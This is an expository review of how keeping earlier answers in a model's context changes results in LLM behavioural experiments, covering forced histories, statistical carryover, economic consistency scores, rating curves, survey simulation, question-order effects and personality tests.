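Ordinary cumulative runs already contain a small randomised experiment if the model samples its answers. Suppose 100 runs start with identical text, and the model picks A in round 1 of 60 runs and B in the other 40. Random sampling decided which runs got which answer, so before round 2 the runs differ only in that answer and any reasoning the model produced with it. Suppose the model then picks A in round 2 of 45 of the 60 runs (75%) and 20 of the 40 (50%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and similarity between the questions cannot explain it because every run had the same questions.

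This works cleanly only for the first two rounds. The answer in round 11 depends on the ten before it, so a link between rounds 11 and 12 could reflect something that happened in round 3. To study later rounds, the experimenter has to set the earlier answers, which is called a forced history. In the simplest case, two histories differ in a single token. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) uses such a pair, in which the model's earlier answer is either "Yes" or "No".

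Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier answers from the effect of conversation length by replacing a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. With no errors in the history, accuracy in turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. When they raised the share of errors, accuracy in the same turn fell further. Since the length had not changed, the errors must have caused the additional loss. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

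The effect can also depend on the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller, with either their own earlier messages or a real controller's in the history. Under three light prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. Under an overly detailed prompt, models that saw their own messages got worse within ten turns and never recovered, because each bare acknowledgement made another more likely. With the real controller's messages, performance stayed steady through all 36 turns, but a new error appeared. Those messages contained details such as wind and altimeter settings, and the models began to add such details with invented values.

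A forced answer may also differ from any answer the model would have given. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own answer in only 8.8%. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) told models that they had previously answered a moral dilemma with a position they had not favoured. GPT-4o then preferred the planted position in about 90% of trials, while five newer models did so in 12% to 42%. The effect depended largely on the word "your". When the prompt attributed the same position to another AI, GPT-4o adopted it in 17% of trials.

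A forced history therefore measures the effect of the particular answer planted, including the effects of how plausible it is and whose answer it appears to be. To estimate the effect in ordinary runs, the experimenter should plant answers that the model often gives when queried independently, and place them in the model's own turn.

### How much information does a run contain?

Carryover also affects how precisely a study can measure a model's average choice. As an illustration, suppose a model picks A 60% of the time and its answers follow a Markov chain with a trace of 1.31, so the carryover from one answer to the next is 0.31. The chance of A is then

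after A: 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.724

after B: 0.6 − 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.414.

Over a long run, this multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 1.9. Twenty-five rounds therefore have an *effective sample size* of 25/1.9, which means they carry about as much information as 13 independent answers. The loss is moderate, and longer runs make up for it, because the influence of any one answer soon fades.

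A second illustration, known as a *Pólya urn*, starts with three balls marked A and two marked B. In each round, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another with the same letter. The chance of A in the first round is again 60%, and across many runs the average share of A stays at 60%. But each draw permanently changes the urn's contents. If the first ball is A, the chance of A in any later round is 67%, whether round 2 or round 100, and if the first ball is B, the chance is 50%.

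The table shows how much the share of A varies from run to run, measured by its standard deviation.

| Process | Runs of 25 rounds | Runs of 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Markov chain, trace 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Pólya urn | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In the urn, the standard deviation never falls below 0.20, however long the run. A run of 25 draws gives only as much information as 5 independent answers, and even an endless run gives only as much as 6. But the trace between consecutive draws, calculated over many runs, is only 1.17, lower than in the Markov example. A low trace therefore does not rule out strong path dependence. A researcher also has to check whether whole runs differ from one another more than runs of independent answers would.

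Such differences do not prove path dependence either. The urn produces exactly the same pattern of answers as a group of simulated subjects who each have their own fixed preference for A and answer every round independently. If the script gives each run a different persona, one cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. If all runs start from the same text and ask the same questions in the same order, the subjects do not differ at the outset, so extra variation between runs is evidence of path dependence.

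Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, found that differences between whole conversations can matter more than correlations between consecutive turns. In 202 conversations between people and chatbots, 65 statistical associations were significant when the analysis treated every turn as independent. A correction based on the correlation between consecutive turns would have left all 65 significant. When Schessl instead resampled whole conversations, 30 (46.2%) were no longer significant. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the percentage may be quite different in other datasets.

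Resampling whole runs, or averaging each run and analysing the averages, gives valid results for both the chain and the urn if there are enough runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat a group of perfectly correlated answers as one observation and uncorrelated answers as separate ones. All three methods treat runs as independent of each other, so the sample size is the number of runs.

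With 100 urn runs of 25 rounds each, the standard error of the overall share of A is 0.022, whereas treating the 2,500 answers as independent would give 0.010. Extending every run to 250 rounds lowers the true standard error only to 0.020, while collecting the same total of 25,000 answers in 1,000 runs of 25 rounds lowers it to 0.007.

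## Does the format change how consistent a model's economic choices are?

The points task in the earlier examples simplifies a standard economics experiment. The full experiment has 25 rounds, each with new exchange rates between points and money. In the risk version, which the earlier examples used, a coin toss picks the account that pays. In the social version, one account pays the subject and the other pays a stranger. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the risk version, each point was worth between 10 cents and a dollar, and the better account always paid at least 50 cents a point.

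Wang and colleagues found large differences in consistency between cumulative chat history and a batch prompt in two of their four models. Each subject divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times. No single split is wrong, because a cautious subject may divide the points evenly and a bolder one may put all 100 on the account with the higher rate. To measure consistency, they used a score from economics for how badly the 25 splits contradict one another.

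### How the score works

An exchange rate acts as a price. If a point in account A earns 2 cents, each cent from A costs half a point. Contradictions are easier to see with whole-number prices, so suppose a model has a budget of 10 to spend on goods A and B in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Model's choice | Cost of this choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
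| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of A, 4 of B | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 of A, 2 of B | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In round 1, the model could have bought its round 2 bundle and had 2 left over, so its choice implies that it prefers 2 of A and 4 of B to that bundle. Its choice in round 2 implies that it prefers the round 2 bundle. A subject who always wants more of both goods cannot have both preferences. In the points task, the same choices would mean putting 80 of the 100 points on the account with the worse rate in both rounds.

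The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, as well as longer loops in which a subject picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A utility function assigns a value to every bundle. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they could have been produced by a utility function that is continuous and concave and rises with the amount of each good.

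The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how serious the contradictions are. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the calculation. A rejected bundle counts as evidence of a preference only if it cost no more than a share e of the budget. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10. The two rejections contradict each other at any e above 0.8 but not at 0.8 itself, so the score is 0.8.

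Economists often take such a score to mean that a subject wasted up to a fifth of its budget, though Andrews notes that Echenique (2021) has raised concerns about common interpretations of the index. The score depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. Even if the other 23 choices in a run contradicted nothing, the two in the table would lower the run's score to 0.8. An average of 0.8 can therefore come from runs with a couple of inconsistent choices or from runs that are inconsistent throughout.

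Twenty-five rounds are enough to make the test demanding. When Chen and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random, 99.9% of them violated GARP. People in their parallel experiment had average consistency scores between 0.963 and 0.985, depending on whether the task concerned risk, time, other people or food. GPT-3.5 averaged at least 0.997 in all four tasks.

### Cumulative history against a batch prompt

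Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each model 100 times in each version of the task, both with cumulative history and with a batch prompt. In their published prompts, the system message and illustrative example were the same in both formats, and the model had to reply in a fixed data format without notes or comments.

The table shows the average CCEI.

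| Model | Risk, cumulative | Risk, batch | Social, cumulative | Social, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

All four declines in the small models were significant at the 1% level. Each run gives only one score, so carryover between rounds does not undermine the test.

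Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity score of 75% because six of the eight comparisons were significant. But two of these are the social scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which were only 0.006 and 0.001 higher in the batch prompt. These differences are too small to matter, so the format had a substantial effect only on the small models.

The difference between formats was large enough to change how those models compare with people. In the human studies that Wang and colleagues cite, average scores range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Llama and Qwen scored within or just above these ranges with cumulative history, but three of their four averages fell below them in the batch prompt. In risky choices, for example, a researcher who used only cumulative history would conclude that Qwen was about as consistent as people, while one who used only the batch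 prompt would conclude that it was much less consistent.

The two larger models had almost no room to improve. Their scores show that neither format made their choices contradictory, but the models may still have chosen differently in each. The CCEI measures only whether some stable preference fits the choices. A model could split its points evenly in every round of a chat and put everything on the better account in every round of a batch prompt, and it would score 1 in both. Finding out whether the format changed GPT-4o's preferences would require comparing its allocations at the same exchange rates in both formats.

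### Why the batch prompt may have hurt the small models

Wang and colleagues suggest that the declines may occur because the batch prompt is limited in "supporting sequential reasoning processes". They did not test this. Access to earlier answers cannot explain the difference on its own, because a model answering a batch prompt also has its earlier answers in context.

In a chat, the exchange rates for each round come just before the model's answer. The batch prompt lists all 25 pairs of rates first, so the model has to use the right pair for each answer. Because this prompt forbids comments, the model cannot restate the rates before each answer.

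Using the wrong pair of rates could lower the score sharply. A model that always puts all 100 points on the account with the higher rate earns a perfect score. But say A pays $1 a point and B pays 50 cents in one round, and the rates are reversed in another. If the model confuses the rates and picks the worse account both times, it gets $50 from B in the first round and $50 from A in the second. It could have bought each of these payoffs for 50 points in the other round, so these two mistakes limit the score for all 25 rounds to at most 0.5.

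The existing answers could show whether the model mixed up neighbouring questions. If it did, its answer to question 17 would often suit the rates in question 16 or 18 better than those in question 17. A further experiment could repeat the relevant rates next to each answer space. If the small models' choices then became consistent again, the problem would mainly be finding the right numbers rather than the lack of back-and-forth conversation.

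Other results from the same study suggest that the small models' choices were easily disrupted. When Wang and colleagues kept the chat history but multiplied all payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000, Qwen's average score in the risk version fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. This scaling multiplies both rates by the same number, so it does not change the trade-off between the accounts. Replacing free answers with a list of 21 options also lowered both small models' scores, to 0.853 for Llama and 0.902 for Qwen in the risk version.

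GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to wording. Chen and colleagues normally stated rates in the form "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". When they switched to the form "1.25 points return 1 dollar", its average score in the social version fell from 0.997 to 0.698, although the budgets were the same. That drop is larger than any the batch prompt caused. GPT-3.5 scored 0.997 with the normal wording even though Chen and colleagues had probably sent all 25 questions in one request, so a batch prompt does not always make a model inconsistent. Its effect is also hard to separate from a general difficulty with unfamiliar presentation.

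*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to features that should not matter economically. One such feature is whether 25 questions arrive together or one at a time. A model that scores 1 in a chat and 0.74 in a batch prompt is coherent in the chat, but that score does not carry over to the batch prompt.

### What copying does to the score

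Neither of the formats that Wang and colleagues compared is an independent query. This matters because a model can earn a perfect CCEI by repeating itself. If it answers "60, 40" in all 25 rounds, it always spends 60% of its budget on A and 40% on B, whatever the rates. Those are exactly the choices of a subject who maximises

U = x_A^0.6 × x_B^0.4,

where x_A and x_B are the payoffs from the two accounts. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas utility function. A model that copied its first answer 24 times would satisfy GARP without reading a single exchange rate.

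GPT-3.5's high scores might have come from choices clustered in one area, so Chen and colleagues tested whether it obtained less from an account when that account became relatively more expensive. They correlated the ratio of the two payoffs with the ratio of the two prices. A correlation of −1 means that it always obtained less. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.951 and −0.992, compared with −0.673 to −0.826 for people.

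This check cannot detect copying. If a model always answers "60, 40", its payoff is 60 times the rate for A and 40 times the rate for B. When A's rate falls, the payoff from A falls too, even though the split hasn't changed. The correlation is exactly −1, which is better than any of GPT-3.5's averages.

In a more informative analysis, they estimated a parameter ρ for how strongly GPT-3.5 moved its points towards the better rate. A constant split gives a ρ of 0, and putting everything on the better account gives 1. The estimates for the four tasks ranged from 0.466 to 0.520, so GPT-3.5 was not just repeating one pair of numbers. They are close to 0.5, the value a model would produce by dividing its points in proportion to the two rates, for example 67 and 33 when A pays double. That rule also earns a perfect score, and a model can apply it without seeing any other round.

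A model may still have picked up the rule from its own first answers and kept following it. Suppose a model's baseline answer is "20, 80" half the time and "80, 20" the other half, regardless of the rates. In a chat, it copies its first answer for the rest of the run, so every run scores 1 and the results look like those of perfectly consistent subjects with two different tastes. Asked the same questions as independent queries, the model mixes the two answers within each set of 25. It produces the contradiction from the worked example whenever it answers "20, 80" in a round where A pays double and "80, 20" in one where B pays double. Twenty-five rounds of varied rates contain about 150 pairs of unlike answers, so at least one contradiction is almost certain.

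Varying the temperature does not show whether a model is consistent because it follows a firm rule or because it sticks to the pattern of its earlier answers. Wang and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on any of their models' CCEI. The models may have had a firm rule that random sampling rarely disturbed. But they could see the history throughout, so a randomly chosen first answer could also have set the pattern for the run.

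With independent queries, a model cannot earn a high score by copying its earlier answers. It has to give compatible answers in 25 conversations that share only the instructions. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proves that under certain conditions, a CCEI of 1 guarantees that the choices satisfy GARP. Without those conditions, exact ties in cost can break the guarantee. One condition is that each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own round. Independent queries meet this condition by design, but a cumulative chat or a batch prompt may not. Such ties are probably too rare to have affected the averages in the table much.

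*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory presumes a single agent who chooses from several budgets. With independent queries, the CCEI measures whether the choices from 25 separate conversations look like those of one such agent. A low score would not show that the model contradicts itself within a conversation.

Wang and colleagues may already have some of the data for the missing comparison, because the first round of a cumulative run is in effect an independent query. They have 100 such answers for each model in each version. If the random rates differed from run to run, anyone with the data could divide these answers into four sets of 25 and calculate a CCEI for each. Four scores would give only a rough estimate, but a drop as large as Qwen's would probably be visible. Collecting proper runs would cost only a few dollars per model.

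The three designs may well give similar scores for current reasoning models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared reasoning and conversational models in one-shot choices between risky options. The reasoning models were less affected by the order and framing of the options, and tended to choose the one with the highest expected payoff. In the risk version of the points task, a model that maximises expected payoff puts all its points on the better account, which gives a CCEI of 1 whether or not it sees its earlier answers. The four models in the format comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two whose scores fell were small for their time. But the social version has no single payoff to maximise, so reasoning models' choices could vary more there.

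### A trial with people

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues registered an experiment that gives the same task to people in three formats, with 100 people in each:

- All 25 rounds appear on one page.
- Each round appears on a new page that also shows all previous questions and answers.
- Each round appears on a new page with no record of previous rounds.

These correspond to the batch prompt, cumulative chat history and independent queries. The October 2025 version of the paper reports no model condition with independent queries. Every participant completes 25 risk rounds and 25 social rounds in random order, and the main outcome is the CCEI. About one participant in 30 receives a bonus based on one randomly selected round. The trial was due to end on 15 September 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in July, contains no results.

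The trial should easily detect differences as large as those in the small models. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a trial with two groups of 100 would detect a true difference of 0.02 about 80% of the time. Small improvements would be harder to detect, because people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues already averaged 0.980 out of a maximum of 1 in the risk version.

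Even if the human results are clear, the formats will not exactly match those used with models. On a single page, people can usually change an answer before submitting, while a model writes its answers in order and cannot revise them. People can also remember their earlier choices when the page shows no record of them. Someone who decided in round 1 to put about 60 points on the better account will probably remember that in round 12. If people score the same with and without the record, they could have stable preferences or could be remembering their own rule, so the result would not predict how a model behaves without its history.

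## Do ratings and survey answers change when earlier answers stay in view?

Ratings and survey answers often have no fixed reference point. If a model rates how happy it would be to win £5, neither 10 nor 40 is wrong, so its answer may depend heavily on what else is in the conversation. Marks and Vollberg tested this by giving the same rating task in three of the four designs.

### How good would it feel to win £12?

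In the first study, the model imagines picking one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning a stated amount and otherwise getting nothing. It then rates how it would feel about the win, or in other trials about a loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The task uses 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12, each as a win and as a loss. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, completed 30 runs in each of three conditions: independent queries, a "memory" condition and a batch prompt.

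The "memory" condition presented earlier trials as a written history, not as a chat. The heading, "HISTORY OF PREVIOUS TRIALS", did not indicate who had given the answers. This could matter because in Wang and Koch's experiment GPT-4o adopted a planted position far more often when the prompt called it "your" earlier answer. A cumulative chat might therefore have a stronger or weaker effect than the one reported here.

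Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a curve:

rating = β × amount^ρ.

The scale β is the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ sets the curve's shape. At ρ = 1 the curve is a straight line, so doubling the amount doubles the rating. At ρ = 0.5, quadrupling the amount doubles the rating, and at ρ near 0 every win gets almost the same rating. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted curves.

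| Model | Design | Exponent, wins | Exponent, losses | Rating for winning £0.20 | Rating for winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Independent query | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| | Written history | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 48 |
| | Batch prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Independent query | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| | Written history | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4 | 44 |
| | Batch prompt | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1 | 50 |

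The largest prize is 60 times the smallest. GPT-5-nano rated it about twice as highly as the smallest with independent queries, four times as highly with a written history and 55 times as highly in the batch prompt.

The second study replaced the gambles with percentage moves in a stock that the model might own. The exponents rose in the same order: 0.26 to 0.43 with independent queries, 0.52 to 0.68 with a history of ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 in the batch prompt.

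Marks and Vollberg explain the pattern by whether the model can compare amounts. If the prompt contains only "£5", the model has to rely on what it has learned about how people describe winning money. If the prompt also includes the model's earlier rating of 20 for £2, it can rate £5 in proportion.

The batch prompt probably exaggerates this effect. It asked for a bare list of whole numbers, and in 25 of its 30 runs GPT-5-nano gave the rounded amount as its rating, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Such ratings form an almost perfectly straight line but require little judgement about feelings. The written history is better evidence because the model still gave one rating per request. It also made the prompt longer, and no control condition used irrelevant text of the same length, though length alone seems unlikely to straighten the curve.

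### Runs drift apart

With the written history, runs differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In some runs the ratings rose in a straight line, and in others they jumped almost at once to a high value and stayed there. With independent queries, the same type of curve fitted 28 of Kimi's 30 runs best. With a history, Kimi's runs split between five types, and the most common covered only 15. An exponent of 0.56 therefore describes the pooled ratings but may not describe many individual runs.

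The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings between a £1 win and a £1 loss was about eight times as wide with a history as without one for Kimi, and about six times as wide for GPT-5-nano. The history runs contained half as many ratings, but that alone would normally widen an interval by only about 1.4 times.

This looks like path dependence. Each run presented the amounts in its own order, which cannot matter when every question is an independent query. When the model sees the history, starting with £12 gives it a different reference point from starting with £0.20. The first rating is also partly random, and later ratings may be scaled to fit it. The study can't separate these two influences, because the order and the early answers both varied between runs.

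### Gains, losses and choices

People usually show *loss aversion* when they choose between gambles, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. When nine chat models rated gains and losses in independent queries, eight gave more weight to gains than to losses, a pattern Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the very top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

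The result depended on the design for the two models tested in every condition. With a written history, GPT-5-nano still rated small gains more intensely than small losses, but it rated losses more intensely above about £10. Kimi no longer showed a significant difference. In the batch prompt, the difference disappeared for GPT-5-nano, while Kimi rated losses more intensely than gains. In the stock task, both models favoured gains significantly only with independent queries.

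The effect of format complicates the comparison with people. In the human experiment that Marks and Vollberg adapted (Charpentier et al., 2016), participants rated gains and losses about equally. Marks and Vollberg present the models' preference for gains as a departure from that result. But the participants rated outcomes one after another and could remember their earlier ratings, so the condition with a written history matches their task most closely. In that condition, one of the two models did not clearly differ from people in how it rated gains relative to losses.

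The models also chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5-nano almost always chose the option with the higher expected payoff in all three designs. When each choice was an independent query, Kimi took 94% of the gambles with a higher expected payoff than the sure amount and 10% of those with a lower one. With a written history, these rates were 74% and 26%, so its choices became much less sensitive to the payoffs. In the batch prompt, they were 82% and 2%.

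Kimi's choices also changed in the second study, where the history contained only ratings. Copying earlier choices could therefore explain its result only in the first study, where the history included them. In the second study, the share of better gambles that Kimi accepted fell from 99.9% in independent queries to 91.7% with its ratings in view. When the gamble and the alternative had the same expected payoff, Kimi never gambled in an independent query but did so 33% of the time with its ratings in view. The ratings or the longer prompt must have affected these choices.

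The ratings may not have caused Kimi's choices. In the first study, when the conversation history was kept, Marks and Vollberg could predict those choices better from each run's own ratings than from a single money-based formula for all runs. But a money-based formula fitted to each run separately did better still. Kimi may have treated money unusually in the same runs in which it gave unusual ratings.

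None of the designs produced human-like loss aversion in choices. The usual measure, λ, is 1 when gains and losses count equally. Estimates for people are around 2. In the first study, Kimi's λ was 1.07 with independent queries, 1.18 with a history and 1.28 in the batch prompt, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 1.00 and 1.04.

### People also judge differently when they can compare

Psychologists distinguish *separate evaluation*, in which a person judges one option alone, from *joint evaluation*, in which the person sees several options together. Preferences can reverse between the two, and Hsee (1996) explained that this happens because some features are hard to judge without a comparison. A buyer who sees only a dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover may not know whether 20,000 is a lot, but can easily see the tear. If the buyer also sees an intact dictionary with 10,000 entries,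 the difference in size is clear and may matter more than the cover.

Amounts of money seem to work similarly in the rating task. Winning is easy to recognise as good, but it is hard to say how good £5 is on a scale that ends at 50 without other amounts to compare it with. Parducci's range-frequency theory of human judgement (1965) also predicts that people who rate a set of items will spread their ratings over the available range.

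The similarity to people does not extend to gains and losses. People tend to show more loss aversion when they compare a gain with a loss, whereas in these models comparison mostly reduced the difference between the two. Researchers therefore cannot assume that showing a model its earlier answers will make its ratings more human in every respect.

### Simulated survey respondents

Many researchers give a model the profile of a real person and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) compared cumulative chat history, a batch prompt and independent queries. Ten models answered 16 questions on behalf of 7,530 respondents to an American election survey. Each question asked how warmly the respondent felt towards a social group, from 0 to 100.

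Kreutner and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. The *mean absolute error* compares each simulated answer with that person's real one. The *Wasserstein distance* compares the distribution of simulated answers in a group with the real distribution, regardless of who gave which answer. Suppose two people answered 20 and 80. If the model answers 50 for both, both measures equal 30. If it answers 80 for the first person and 20 for the second, the mean absolute error is 60 but the Wasserstein distance is zero.

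Keeping the chat history hardly changed the error for individuals. In nine of the ten models, errors were roughly 18 to 24 points and differed by about one point or less between chat history and independent queries. The spread within groups improved more. Compared with independent queries, chat history lowered the Wasserstein distance in nine models, and a batch prompt lowered it in eight. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 14.7 with independent queries to 14.2 with chat history and 13.6 with the batch prompt.

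These gains are modest for most models, and running time can also matter in a large survey. The Llama model took nine and a half hours with chat history, under three and a half with independent queries and about one and a half with the batch prompt. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the batch prompt as the default, provided researchers check it against the other designs for their own model and task.

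*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) discusses how accurate answers to separate questions can still produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose half of a group supports both a tax and a subsidy, and the other half opposes both. Independent queries with the same group description can correctly give 50% support for each policy. But if the answers are combined at random, only 25% of the simulated respondents will support both, and half will support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the real group does.

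Showing the model its earlier answers is the natural way to make its answers fit together, but the total support for each policy may not stay accurate. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* therefore combines two models, one trained on how often people choose each answer and the other on which answers occur together. Independent queries may be enough for a study that reports only the share of support for each policy, but a study that sorts respondents into types needs each respondent's answers to fit together.

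### Question order and the QQ equality

When questions share a context, their order can affect the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave Gemini a whole media survey in one request and repeated it with the questions in the same order and in random order. When the order stayed the same, up to 14% of the simulated people changed their answer to a question, which was ordinary variation between repeats. With random order, up to 32% did. The overall error against the real survey changed only from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the activities that the model overestimated or underestimated stayed the same.

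Kang examined order effects with a stricter test, the *QQ equality*. QQ stands for "quantum question", because the equality follows from a model of human judgement that uses mathematics from quantum physics. The equality holds if the share of respondents who say yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both question orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the order changed both politicians' ratings, yet the share of respondents who gave them different answers was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Earlier researchers found that the equality holds closely across 72 sets of human data.

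The equality can hold even when order has a large effect. For one pair of questions, Kang's model answered yes to both with probability 38.7% and no to both with probability 61.3%. In the reverse order, it always answered no to both. The equality holds because the two answers always matched in both orders, even though reversing the order lowered each question's "yes" share by 38.7 points.

Kang read the model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The script records how likely the model is to say yes or no to the first question. It then inserts each possible answer into the history in turn and records the probabilities for the second question. Unlike Marks and Vollberg, Kang kept the exchange as separate chat turns.

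Each question was asked both first and second in its pair, so the difference between its results shows the effect of one earlier exchange. In 12 of the 18 pairs, the "yes" share for at least one question changed by more than 30 percentage points between the two positions. These shifts are far larger than those in the Clinton–Gore poll, but they come from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for five, but Kang warns against drawing conclusions about how the model forms its answers. A survey result of 60% means that people disagreed, whereas the model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of the 18 pairs. Kang calls this *saturation* and counts a pair as saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way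 were still saturated. An order effect in such a model is often a switch from one near-certain answer to another, and these switches can satisfy or break the equality for many reasons.

The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 pairs, Kang labelled the options A and B, then swapped the labels and averaged the two sets of results. In four pairs, the swap alone changed whether the equality held. Some of the large order effects may therefore be averages of a complete reversal under one labelling and no change under the other. Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the labels before interpreting such results.

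### Personality tests with and without history

In a personality questionnaire, people rate how well many short statements describe them. The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item test to seven models, once with a separate query for each item and once with all earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

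The researchers ran each test three times while varying one feature, such as the temperature, the wording of the options or their order. They then counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. Keeping earlier answers in view increased this agreement in 26 of 35 comparisons and reduced it in eight. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement, for example, rose from 45% to 91% when the order of the options changed, but fell from 53% to 33% when the wording of the instructions changed. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, became less consistent in three of its five tests.

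This appears to contradict Marks and Vollberg, whose runs became less alike with a history. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Sandhan and colleagues used the same order in all three runs, so the models probably gave similar early answers each time and then continued the same pattern. Marks and Vollberg gave every run its own order, so the runs could begin differently and grow less alike as each continued its own pattern. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

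Answers were more consistent when the history was present, but every model examined for this also changed some of its responses to identical items. The trait scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo shifted most. A researcher could therefore get two stable but different personality profiles from one model, with and without the history.

Sandhan and colleagues tested how much the earlier answers mattered by replacing all of them with the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose this option two or three times in 120 items. With the altered history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. A history of identical answers is an extreme case, but it shows that some models' scores can depend almost entirely on what they appear to have said before. Gemini's and Llama's profiles also changed when the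 order of the questions changed, especially when the test grouped questions by trait, while the GPT models' profiles stayed fairly stable.

Sandhan and colleagues argue that personality tests should include conversation history, partly because it brought role-playing models closer to human ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose traits people had already rated. With history, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21. The improvement is worth checking on newer models, but it is small compared with the gain in consistency between runs. Runs can agree more with each other without the portrayal becoming much more accurate.

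### When the questions give the test away

Earlier questions can also reveal what the researcher is measuring. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, with a fresh session for each batch. As the batches grew, the answers moved towards traits people admire. GPT-4's average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores, a very large effect.

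Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test but asked only one question, its answers shifted about as much as when they asked five at once. GPT-4 had no earlier answers in view, so knowing the purpose of the test was enough to produce the shift. Changing the order of the questions made little difference. Reversing the wording of the items, so that agreeing meant having less of a trait, roughly halved the effect, which suggests that a tendency to agree with any statement explains only part of it.

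O'Malley later found a similar shift in health questionnaires (*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, 2026). In April 2025, four OpenAI models answered questions about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle as "a random member of the public", either one item per request or all items together. Presenting all items together produced significantly healthier answers in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

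O'Malley acknowledges that the experiment cannot show why the answers differed. The model's training may favour answers that produce a respectable score, but the longer prompt could also have changed the tone or moved the answers towards the middle of the scale.

The published averages for real people suggest another possibility, that seeing the full questionnaire helped the models recognise what typical answers look like. The general population averages around 3 on the depression questionnaire, so 5.6 is a more plausible answer for a random member of the public than 17.5. The batch answers were closer to the human average than the isolated ones in 15 of the 16 combinations. The difference was very small in one of those 15, GPT-4o mini on alcohol, where the model reported more drinking in the batch prompt, the opposite of a socially desirable shift. O'Malley cautions that the human averages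 come from particular populations and serve only as rough reference points.

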